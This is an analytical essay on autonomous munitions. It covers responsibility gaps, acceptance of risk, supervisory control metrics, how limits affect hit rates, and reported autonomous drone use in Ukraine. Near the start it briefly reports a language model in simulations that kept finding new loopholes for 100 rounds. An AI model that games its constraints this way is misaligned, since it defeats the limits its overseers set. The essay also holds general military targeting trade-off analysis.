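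The village's power line may be one of these. But once such an incident became widely known, later deployers who made the same mistake would have no excuse. Experience therefore closes the responsibility gap for surprises that recur, but it does less when software keeps finding new loopholes, as the language model in Liu and colleagues' simulations did for 100 rounds.

### Accepting a risk

Now suppose the deployers did consider what might go wrong, and know that the munition hits the wrong object in about 1% of missions. They launch it anyway, and it destroys a milk lorry. According to the ownership argument, the strike is theirs because they accepted this possibility. But they accepted only a small risk, and nobody decided to attack a milk lorry.

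The difference is smaller for whoever authorises the missions as a group. If each mission has a 1% chance of a wrong strike, an army that flies 100 of them should expect about one, and the people who approve the programme can plan for it. The officer in charge of a single mission accepted only the 1% chance. Responsibility for the wrong strike therefore seems to lie more with those who accepted that error rate than with the officer who launched the munition. Simpson and Müller's discussion of the anti-malarial drug gives a reason to look at the whole programme. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is acceptable, because that depends on the rate among all patients. They also say governments have a duty to decide what error rate is acceptable for autonomous weapons.

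In their view, that rate must meet two conditions. The weapon must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam that might burst but still puts the villagers below at less risk than natural floods did. If both conditions hold, a civilian killed by mistake had a right to her life, but nobody ought to have acted differently.

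Limits can determine whether a weapon meets these conditions. At the lowest error rate in the earlier model, the chance of at least one false attack was 18% under the wide envelope and 5% under the tight one. Suppose every false attack endangers civilians, and soldiers on the same mission would have a 10% chance of making such a mistake. The weapon would then pose less risk than the soldiers under the tight envelope, but more under the wide one. The deployers would still have to show that a smaller envelope was not feasible.

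Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard try to base full responsibility on a person's acceptance of risk. According to *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023), they propose that armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could foresee. They call this a "moral gambit" because the person hopes that nothing unforeseen will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does. The person must accept freely and understand the weapon well, so an army cannot make acceptance a duty of a particular post.

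A promise to take the blame does not turn an unforeseen event into the promiser's decision, just as a father who agrees to pay his daughter's parking fines does not decide where she parks. If it did, deployers would be responsible for everything in the reachable set, whether or not they had considered it, and limits would only reduce the risk they took. The promise does have practical value, since a commander whose reputation is at stake will probably study the map more carefully.

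Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for weapons intended to kill people, because the commander would be gambling with other people's lives. They would permit it, with safeguards, for weapons meant to destroy equipment or to disable people without killing them. A radar-hunting munition might qualify because its target is equipment, but the radar's crew may be next to it, and then the commander would still be gambling with their lives.

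Sparrow would not accept such a promise for the sophisticated machines that concern him, because he thinks a commander is no more responsible for these machines' choices than for a subordinate's disobedience. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of child soldiers. Children may choose whom to shoot, but the adults who armed them are responsible, because it was wrong to give weapons to people who were not competent to use them. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver take the car out alone.

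This is a good reply for weapons that nobody should have launched, but it is less convincing for a munition that passed rigorous tests and flew over an area its deployers had checked carefully. That munition is more like a driver who has passed her test. Someone who lends her a car is not normally responsible if she crashes it, but unlike the munition, she can answer for the crash herself.

### How much the weapon may still decide

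Armed forces buy adaptive weapons because they can respond to things their deployers did not foresee. Limits that exclude everything the deployers did not consider may leave such a weapon with little to adapt to, while looser limits may let it do something nobody considered. Deployers therefore seem unable to keep a weapon adaptive and still be answerable for everything it does.

This goes too far, because a weapon can respond to unforeseen facts by choosing among actions that people have foreseen. Deployers who accept a strike on the radar anywhere on an empty plateau in the next half hour have considered that kind of strike, even if they do not know where on the plateau the radar will be.

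Another reply is to let the software devise its own solutions only for harmless matters, such as the flight path, while people decide what the munition may strike and how. This division is sensible because wind and enemy fire can change from minute to minute, but the choice of flight path can also cause harm. Anti-aircraft shells fired at the munition may come down on a town. Devitt mentions that even underwater vehicles simply crossing a stretch of ocean might damage a protected reef or enter another state's waters.

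Deployers therefore also have to restrict the route, perhaps to a corridor that avoids towns and borders. New routes within the corridor are probably harmless. To draw the corridor, someone has to imagine how a flight path could hurt people. This is the same kind of task as listing the relevant features of a strike, but it is easier because a route can do harm in fewer ways than an attack can.

The table shows how the trade-off changes as deployers leave different decisions to the munition.

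| The munition decides | What it can adapt to | A surprise that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| When to dive at a radar that people have chosen | The radar switching on and off | A family has just arrived beside it |
| Which route to fly within a corridor | Wind and enemy fire | Shells fired at the munition land on a farm |
| Which radar in the area to attack | Radars that move or go silent | The chosen radar is beside a new clinic |
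| How to silence the radar | Almost any obstacle | A village loses its electricity |

Deployers can reduce the first three surprises by getting recent pictures of the area and keeping the flight short. These steps do little to protect the village's electricity, because deployers would look for the power line only if they had already thought of it. The conflict between adaptiveness and ownership is therefore sharpest for weapons that invent their own methods. Devitt is similarly modest about her directives, suggesting that people may be able to plan in advance for only some of a system's functions. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

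### Who owns the bounds

Different people usually set different limits on a weapon, though the discussion so far has treated the deployer as one person. Engineers may choose the target profile years before the mission. Staff officers set the area where the weapon may attack, and the commander sets the flight time and signs the order.

Suppose the munition strikes the airport's radar under the wide envelope. The engineers knew that their profile matched some civilian radars, and put this in the manual. The staff knew about the airport but assumed that the munition would ignore civilian radars. The commander knew neither fact. Together they knew enough to foresee the strike, but none of them foresaw it.

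Combining what each of them knew does not produce a considered set, because nobody considered the strike. The tracing condition rules this out by requiring at least one person to properly understand the whole system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want a person's responsibility to match her ability and authority to control the system. A commander who had no access to the manual and could not change the profile would therefore be less responsible than one who never asked.

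Devitt's directive would state which functions the manufacturer answers for and which behaviour the commander authorised. She suggests that, as a general rule, a higher commander should understand the directive for every weapon under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. She considers holding the whole team collectively responsible, but thinks specific people have to answer for actions in war.

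Involving more people need not leave each with a smaller share. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an existing measure that cognitive researchers have used in several studies. It gives each person a score of

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's choice decisive. In the airport case, the engineers could have narrowed the profile, the staff could have drawn a smaller circle, and the commander could have asked either of them about civilian radars. Any one of these would have prevented the strike, so N is zero and each party scores 1. Suppose instead that three officers approved the mission unanimously when a majority would have been enough. One other officer would have to switch sides before any particular vote became decisive,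 so each scores ½. The scores need not add up to 1, and a third signature on the order does not automatically reduce what the first two people answer for.

If the munition breaches its bounds and strikes something a kilometre outside its area, it has done what the deployers ruled out, so the ownership argument gives no reason to hold them answerable. Simpson and Müller's bridge analogy is more useful here. The engineers are responsible if the run-time monitor was defective, and so are the officials who licensed it if they failed to test it properly. The commander is responsible if she launched the munition into jamming that the manual warned about, like a driver who takes an overweight truck onto the bridge. If the monitor has a known failure rate of one flight in 1,000 and the mission was otherwise normal, perhaps nobody is to blame, or perhaps the people who accepted that rate are.

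Devitt describes a similar division in legislation that Australia was considering for self-driving cars. The company that made the software would be liable for an accident the software caused while in control, and the human would be liable for her own errors after taking over.

This way of dividing responsibility gives commanders a bad incentive. If the boundary is 6 km from the centre, the commander answers for a strike at 5 km, but if the boundary is 4 km, the same strike is a breach and the engineers may have to answer for it instead. A commander who worried about blame might set a tighter boundary than the weapon could keep to. To prevent this, an armed force could treat setting such a boundary as the commander's own mistake. That fits Simpson and Müller's requirement that commanders use a weapon only within parameters that its required reliability covers.

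### What a supervisor adds

If limits leave part of the responsibility gap open, armed forces might hope to close it by having a person approve each strike. Douer and Meyer developed their own measure, the ResQu model, to calculate how much such a person contributes to the outcome. Let Z be the outcome, such as attack or no attack, and let Y be everything the machine detected, inferred and recommended. The human's share is

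Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows nothing about the particular case. H(Z | Y) is how uncertain it still is to someone who knows what the machine did. In the model, only the human can account for this remaining uncertainty, so dividing it by H(Z) gives the human's share of the outcome, from 0 to 1.

For illustration, suppose a machine recommends attacking half of the objects it finds. H(Z) is then 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

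| How often the operator follows the machine | Uncertainty left, H(Z given Y) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an operator who has separate information about each object, combines it rationally with the machine's advice and makes the final decision. The operator's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. If they were equally good, the share was 40% to 60% when both were accurate and 60% to 80% when both were poor. The share was the same whether the machine needed the operator's approval or would attack unless the operator stopped it.

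These results assume that the operator and the machine's designers weigh the possible mistakes the same way. When they weighed them differently, the operator relied less on the machine and her share rose, in one case from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. The model also leaves out time pressure and assumes that the operator knows exactly how reliable the machine is, so we can learn little from it about a tired officer with ten seconds to decide.

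The score measures an operator's share in causing an outcome, not her share of the blame. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who carefully checked its advice and found it correct every time would score zero. Douer and Meyer do not want people to treat a low score as grounds for punishment. They warn that keeping a person with little real influence in the loop may expose her to unjustified legal liability.

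The measure also leaves out limits that people set before launch. These limits stay the same throughout a mission, so they add nothing to the uncertainty attributed to the human. If a munition makes every decision after launch, its deployers therefore score zero, even if they set its boundaries to keep it away from the airport. This score does not refute the ownership argument, which is about decisions before launch. But the measure suggests that a supervisor will seldom fill the gap if she sees much the same as a machine that recognises targets better than she does. She can add more if she has information that the machine lacks, such as news of a ceasefire.

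### When a zone becomes a permission

During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces declared parts of the countryside free-fire zones, where troops could fire without the usual clearance. Commanders assumed civilians had left, often because the authorities had warned them or moved them out. Many people had stayed or come back because their homes and fields were there, and troops sometimes treated anyone they found as an enemy. Staying in such a zone does not make a civilian a lawful target.

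A free-fire zone is a limit on area, and someone considered the area before accepting fire inside it. But that decision about the area could easily replace any decision about the people in it. Soldiers could think that the officers who drew the zone had already judged it safe to fire there, while the officers assumed that soldiers would judge whom to shoot. Each group could then hold the other responsible, and the limit would have helped to create a responsibility gap.

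The danger is greater with an autonomous weapon, because a soldier in a free-fire zone could see a farmer with a buffalo and hold fire, but a munition that responds only to radar signals would not detect a farmer standing next to its target.

An armed force can make this mistake less likely by how it writes its orders. The order could present the box only as a boundary the munition must not cross. A separate statement would record what people saw when they examined the area and when they last looked. If the statement was more than, say, 30 minutes old, the munition could not take off. Before signing, the commander could ask whether anyone would cancel the launch if a drone's camera showed a family inside the box. If nobody would, people are already treating the box as permission to attack.

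Even a well-designed form can become routine. Devitt worries about people making ethical and legal decisions by ticking boxes instead of thinking seriously. A commander who signs 48 directives in an eight-hour day has only ten minutes per directive to consider everything a munition might find in 50 square kilometres.

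## What limits cost in military effectiveness

A commander who spends an hour on a directive instead of ten minutes will probably understand the mission better, but a mobile radar has 50 more minutes to drive away. The limits themselves can also prevent a munition from hitting its target. The munition may circle an empty valley while the radar transmits from the next one, or run out of permitted time a minute before the radar switches on. But limits can also keep a munition from wasting its only attack on the wrong object, so tighter limits sometimes raise the chance of success.

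### The chance of hitting the radar

Let r be the chance that the munition recognises the radar when it comes across it, and b the chance that the radar is inside the permitted area. The munition also has to reach the radar before it attacks something else. After it has searched x square km, the chance that it has made no false attack is exp(−αx), where α is the false attack rate. If the radar is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, averaging exp(−αx) over the whole area A gives the chance of reaching it:

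(1 − exp(−αA)) / (αA)

The chance of hitting the radar is therefore

P = r × b × (1 − exp(−αA)) / (αA)

Jacques derives this expression and multiplies it by the chance that the warhead destroys the radar, which he sets at 80% in his examples. That factor is the same for both envelopes, so it does not affect the comparison.

Suppose the munition recognises the radar 90% of the time and the radar is certain to be inside the wide envelope. The break-even column shows how likely the radar must be to lie inside the tight envelope for both envelopes to give the same chance of a hit. The figures are illustrative.

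| False attacks per square km (α) | Wide envelope | Tight, radar certainly inside | Tight, 25% chance it is inside | Break-even b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82% | 88% | 22% | 93% |
| 0.005 | 57% | 80% | 20% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 33% | 8% | 27% |

With a reliable munition, the deployers gain six percentage points from the tight envelope if they are right about where the radar is, and lose 60 if they have only a 25% chance of being right. How much a tight envelope reduces effectiveness therefore depends mostly on how good their intelligence is. With a munition that is easily fooled, the tight envelope is better even if the radar is probably outside it, because the munition would almost certainly attack something else before it finished searching the wide one.

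The break-even figures assume that the munition's search order is unrelated to where the radar probably is. Jacques warns that the order matters when the target is more likely to be in some places than others, and Kish and colleagues model a munition that starts at the target's expected position and works outwards. Such a munition searches the inner 50 square km first under either envelope. The wide envelope then never gives a lower chance of a hit, because the munition goes further out only if it has not yet attacked anything.

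Suppose there is a 90% chance that the radar is in the inner area, and α is 0.001. Compared with the tight envelope, the wide one raises the munition's chance of hitting the radar from 79% to 87% and its chance of a false attack from 3% to 5%. Once the munition has searched the inner area without attacking anything, flying on gives it a 44% chance of hitting the radar and an 11% chance of hitting something else. Most commanders would let it fly on if the other object were a decoy in a field, but they should not if it were the airport's radar.

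Deployers can also cover the wide area with four munitions that search 50 square km each. This restores the 88% chance of a hit but raises the expected number of false attacks from 0.10 to 0.17, because the three munitions with no radar in their areas keep searching until they have covered the whole area assigned to them.

### Old information and slow planning

If the target is outside the search area, the chance of finding it is zero no matter how well people plan the search. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) gives the example of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, in which misinformation led searchers to start with the wrong model of where the aircraft could be.

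Rescuers at sea enlarge the search area as time passes. In *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023), the area grew to 1.2 km by 1.2 km, or about 1.4 square km, in a simulation of 20 minutes' drift in the Mediterranean. The area to search for a radar on a truck grows much faster. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 km an hour, the truck could be anywhere in about 89 square km after 20 minutes.

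If the crew drives off at once and is equally likely to be anywhere within reach, the tight envelope is certain to contain the radar for the first 15 minutes. After 20 minutes, the chance that the envelope contains the radar is 56%, and the chance of a hit has fallen from 88% to 49%. After 30 minutes, the chance of a hit is 22%. Five extra minutes of planning can therefore reduce the chance of a hit more than any of the false attack rates considered so far, except the highest.

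Staff can do much of the careful planning before anyone sees the radar, so this argument against it is weaker than it looks. In the previous week, they can mark the valley's clinics, power lines and roads, and rehearse the mission in simulation. After a sighting, they would only have to centre the circle, check recent pictures and ask the commander to sign. This works less well for an army advancing into country it has not studied.

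### How an enemy can exploit the limits

If the enemy knows that the munition stops attacking after 30 minutes, it can switch off its radar and wait. The deployers lose the strike, but for that half hour the radar cannot guide missiles at their aircraft. To keep the radar off for longer, they can launch a second munition as the first one finishes. This costs more than extending the flight of one munition, but it also lets them check the area again.

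The rule "no building within 200 metres" is easier to exploit, since a radar crew that parks in a village is safe from the munition for as long as it stays there. IHL forbids using civilians to shield military objects from attack, but an enemy may do it anyway, and a limit that makes shielding more reliable gives him another reason to try it. The deployers can still attack the radar by other means, such as a missile that an operator aims while watching the street. They can also keep their limits secret and vary them from one mission to the next. States cannot keep a treaty limit secret, so it matters how much an enemy could learn from it. An enemy would learn very little, for example, from a 24-hour cap on a munition that can fly for only two hours.

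Target profiles can also be exploited. Petrol stations in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia have put up plastic sheets at different angles around their gas tanks to confuse the cameras of Russian drones, according to *Savaş alanında korkutan milat* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. These are civilians protecting themselves, but a radar crew could do the same. If the deployers widened the profile in response, it would also match more civilian objects.

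Decoys are often a better choice for the enemy because they use up munitions. Under the tight envelope, the ten decoys in the earlier example would reduce the munition's chance of hitting the real radar from 88% to about 56%.

### Strict settings and lost links

A munition that requires a closer match before it attacks will miss more real targets. Kish and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a munition expected to pass 25 false targets on its flight. With the threshold that maximised hits, it attacked the real target 53.5% of the time and a false one 31.8% of the time. When they capped false attacks at 20%, the best threshold let it attack the real target 48.3% of the time. The cap reduced hits by about five percentage points and false attacks by almost 12, which seems worthwhile if any of the false targets might be civilian.

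They also tested a threshold that changes during the flight. Without a cap on false attacks, the best strategy is to accept weaker and weaker matches as time runs out, which the engineers call a "go for broke" tactic. A fixed threshold is meant to prevent this. In their example, a changing threshold raised the chance of a hit by at most 3.4% over a fixed one, so preventing the tactic reduces effectiveness only slightly.

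Limits on routes can reduce effectiveness more when several munitions search the same area. Jacques found that two munitions do best if they sweep the area in opposite directions and worst if they follow the same path. On the same path, the second munition meets the same false targets from the same angle and tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. A single safe corridor into the area may force both onto the same path. Deployers could avoid some of this loss by clearing two corridors.

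Jamming makes every limit reduce military effectiveness more, because nobody can change the limit after launch. If a munition that may attack only radars passes a missile launcher about to fire on a city, the deployers might want to add launchers to its target class, but they cannot reach it. Commanders who expect jamming will be tempted to set looser limits before launch, in case they need them. The munition may then do many things that its deployers want only in an emergency.

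### What limits save

The deployers waste fewer munitions under the tight envelope, and this is the easiest saving to count. They would need an average of 2.2 munitions to destroy the radar under the wide envelope and 1.6 under the tight one. This assumes that they know where the radar is, that the false attack rate is 0.005 per square km, and that a hit has Jacques's 80% chance of destroying the radar.

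Limits can also save friendly lives. Tighter criteria might have prevented Patriot's attack on the British Tornado in 2003. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, worries that a drone flying 200 km on its own could make an error on the way and attack friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target's area before the search starts.

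Commanders will not use a weapon they do not trust, however many targets it could hit. Kish and colleagues consider a low chance of false attacks crucial if soldiers are to accept autonomous munitions. A commander may be willing to use a munition close to her own troops if it attacks only radars and cannot leave a small circle. Without those limits, she might use it only where she has no troops.

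### Which missions lose most

The value of b explains much of the difference between missions.

| Mission | Is the target likely to be in a small area? | The most costly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a ship against missiles | Yes, because the missile has to come to the ship | Number of engagements |
| Attacking a fixed radar | Yes | None costs much |
| Attacking a mobile radar seen minutes ago | Usually | Area, if the launch is late |
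| Attacking a mobile radar 200 km away | No | Area and duration |
| Attacking many targets with a large group of drones | For some of the targets | Number of engagements in each place |

A ship's crew can accept tight limits on an anti-missile gun's area and target class because missiles are fast, look unlike most other things in the air and have to fly towards the ship. A cap on the number of engagements is riskier, because if the gun may fire at only five missiles before someone renews its permission, a sixth may sink the ship.

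Defence against drones is similar. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (Censor.NET) describes an interceptor that attacks one class of target, the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the technology automates 95% of the interception and had passed combat tests. An operator still selects the target and gives the command to strike. The 95% is the minister's figure for a programme he was promoting, and it measures how much of the work is automatic, not how many Shaheds the interceptors destroy.

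Limits also do little to reduce effectiveness against a fixed radar, but deployers have less reason to use an autonomous weapon against one, since they could send an ordinary missile to its coordinates. Autonomy can still help if the missile loses its link or satellite signal on the way. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from trucks attacked aircraft parked at Russian bases. Ukraine said that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI and armed themselves when they detected targets. The attack hit 41 aircraft by Ukraine's count, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Although the bases were deep inside Russia, it is easy to limit an attack on a parked bomber to a small area.

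Limits greatly reduce effectiveness against a mobile radar at that distance. Suppose a munition takes an hour to fly 200 km. By the time it arrives, the radar could be anywhere within 16 km of where someone last saw it, an area of about 800 square km. The tight envelope covers 6% of this area and gives a 5% chance of a hit, while the wide envelope gives 20%. Searching the whole area would raise the chance to about 62%, but it would take eight hours, and the radar would move in the meantime. Deployers could do better by sending a new position during the flight, if the link works. Otherwise they have to search an area too large to check for civilians, or give up the attack.

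Large groups of drones lose some flexibility. In the earlier example, 20 munitions each had a cell of 10 square km and could make one attack there. If all four radars of an air-defence battery are in the same cell, the group can hit only one of them while the other 19 search elsewhere. Munitions that could move freely between cells might hit all four. Most of this loss is still hypothetical. In early 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that swarming in Ukraine had not gone beyond small experiments.

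### Jamming and hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known figures for what autonomy adds come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since eight drones with a 15% success rate have a 73% chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single drone with autonomous navigation.

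The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers, who want more of these drones, and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who sell them. CSIS reports no controlled trial. If the software replaces highly skilled operators, the comparison also overstates its benefit, because CSIS says elsewhere that such operators succeed 30–50% of the time. A hit counts as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius", which may be anywhere on a tank. Still, exaggeration is unlikely to account for all of such a large improvement.

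In these attacks, the software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, after an operator has chosen and confirmed the target. This matters more for the question of limits, because it means the figures provide little evidence about drones that choose their own targets.

Jamming explains why steering by software helps so much. Small jammers around valuable equipment cut a drone's link within 200–300 metres, when the pilot has to aim most carefully. According to CSIS, drones in combat can recognise a target from about 1 km away on average. The operator can therefore pick the target while the link still works, and the software can steer the drone through the jamming. Links can also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes break one type of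 drone's satellite connection, UNIAN reports.

Large jammers are a harder problem because they can cut the link 10 km from the target, before the operator has seen it. The drone must then choose the target itself or it cannot attack. Both sides first turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reports that countermeasures against these drones are also in development, and that AI targeting is the next stage. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, is working towards drones that can find and attack targets inside a specified zone without any communication.

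A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which took place about two years before it became public in June 2026, used an area limit like this as almost its only limit. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of the drone company Aero Center, described the test to the magazine New Scientist. *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (lrytas.lt, 2026), a Lithuanian account of that article, reports that the drones flew 3–5 km towards the front line in about ten minutes and then attacked whatever the AI found in the area. They had no link and sent back no video. Piloted drones later checked the area, and Kokhanovskyi said the victims were a couple of soldiers and one truck.

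The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* puts the number of drones at ten. Three hits from ten drones would be far below 70–80%, but nobody knows what the others did. They might have found nothing, crashed, or hit something that the piloted drones did not notice. Kokhanovskyi supplied technology for the test but was not there, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. The test is almost worthless as evidence of effectiveness, but it illustrates a disadvantage of having no link, since the army could not learn much from the drones it launched.

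Kokhanovskyi said that the test remained a one-off. 24tv.ua reports that Ukrainian rules effectively bar AI from making the final decision to strike, though Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that the authorities were discussing with companies whether to relax them. The authorities may already have made exceptions. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, cites Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets by itself in Russian-annexed Crimea. According to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), the Ukrainian military still said in October 2026 that humans decide whether to attack.

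Russia appears to have gone further. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe operators sent it to the station, where it chose its own target, probably propane tanks. The drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna to receive an operator's signals. The investigators said its unencrypted code showed what it had been trained to recognise. The drone apparently hit the wall of a building it could not get round.

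All of this comes from one side in the war. New York Times reporters saw two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar said it would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was limited to a narrow class of targets in a small area, and its deployers had presumably accepted a strike on the tanks. Limits make a weapon do what its deployers want, so they do not protect civilians from deployers who want to attack a petrol station.

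Other self-targeting drones may have much broader target classes. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says that developers typically train them to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person". Nobody appears to have published hit rates for the same autonomous drone under wide and narrow limits, so estimates of how much the limits reduce effectiveness still rest on calculation.

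### Rivals without limits

Suppose one army limits its drones to small areas that it has checked for civilians, while its enemy lets drones search without geographic limits. On the figures above, the careful army could have a 22% chance of hitting a mobile radar, compared with 82% for its enemy. The careful army would need almost four times as many munitions for the same result, and the radars it missed would keep helping the enemy shoot down its aircraft. Each side would then feel pressure to loosen its limits, whatever it thought of the risks.

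The pressure against limits is greatest for a country fighting for survival with fewer soldiers than its enemy. CSIS describes removing soldiers from direct combat as an existential necessity for Ukraine. Limits can also lead to civilian deaths if they prevent an attack on a launcher that then fires on a city. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (September 2026), from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, presents the issue as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics. Maksym Savanevskyi goes further in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), whose headline quotes him saying that development is already impossible to stop. He is communications director of The Fourth Law, which makes autonomy modules for drones, so he has an interest in people believing this. He may still be right, but limiting use does not require stopping development.

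One reply is that an enemy without such limits often gains less than this comparison suggests. The 82% assumes a munition that rarely attacks false targets. If α is 0.05, his chance of a hit is 9%, and most of his munitions attack decoys and delivery vans. His drones may also attack his own troops. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily. This reply will weaken as recognition software improves, because a lower false attack rate makes a wide area more attractive.

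Tight limits still allow much of the benefit of autonomy. In Ukraine, the reported jump in hit rates came from drones that finish an attack on a target chosen by a human operator. An army that gave up autonomous target selection would keep that gain wherever its operators can see the target before they lose the link to the drone.

Any advantage from dropping limits may also be short-lived. According to CSIS, an adversary can copy a drone's hardware in weeks, while encryption makes its software much slower to copy. But removing an area limit takes no engineering, since the enemy can do it by editing a mission file. Once both armies have done so, neither has an edge, and civilians face more danger from each. Both armies could then be better off with a common limit, if each could check that the other was complying. That is hard to check for software settings, because they leave no trace that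 a satellite could photograph.

States have to comply with IHL even if their enemies gain by ignoring it, so an army is not allowed to send out drones to attack anything they find just because its rival does. But over open sea or an empty desert, an army could lawfully match its rival's search area, and would probably be foolish not to. The argument for matching a rival is hardest to answer when a mobile launcher is deep in populated country, jamming blocks the link to the weapon, and the launcher may fire before a crewed aircraft can reach it. An army that keeps its limits in such cases will sometimes fail to stop the launch.
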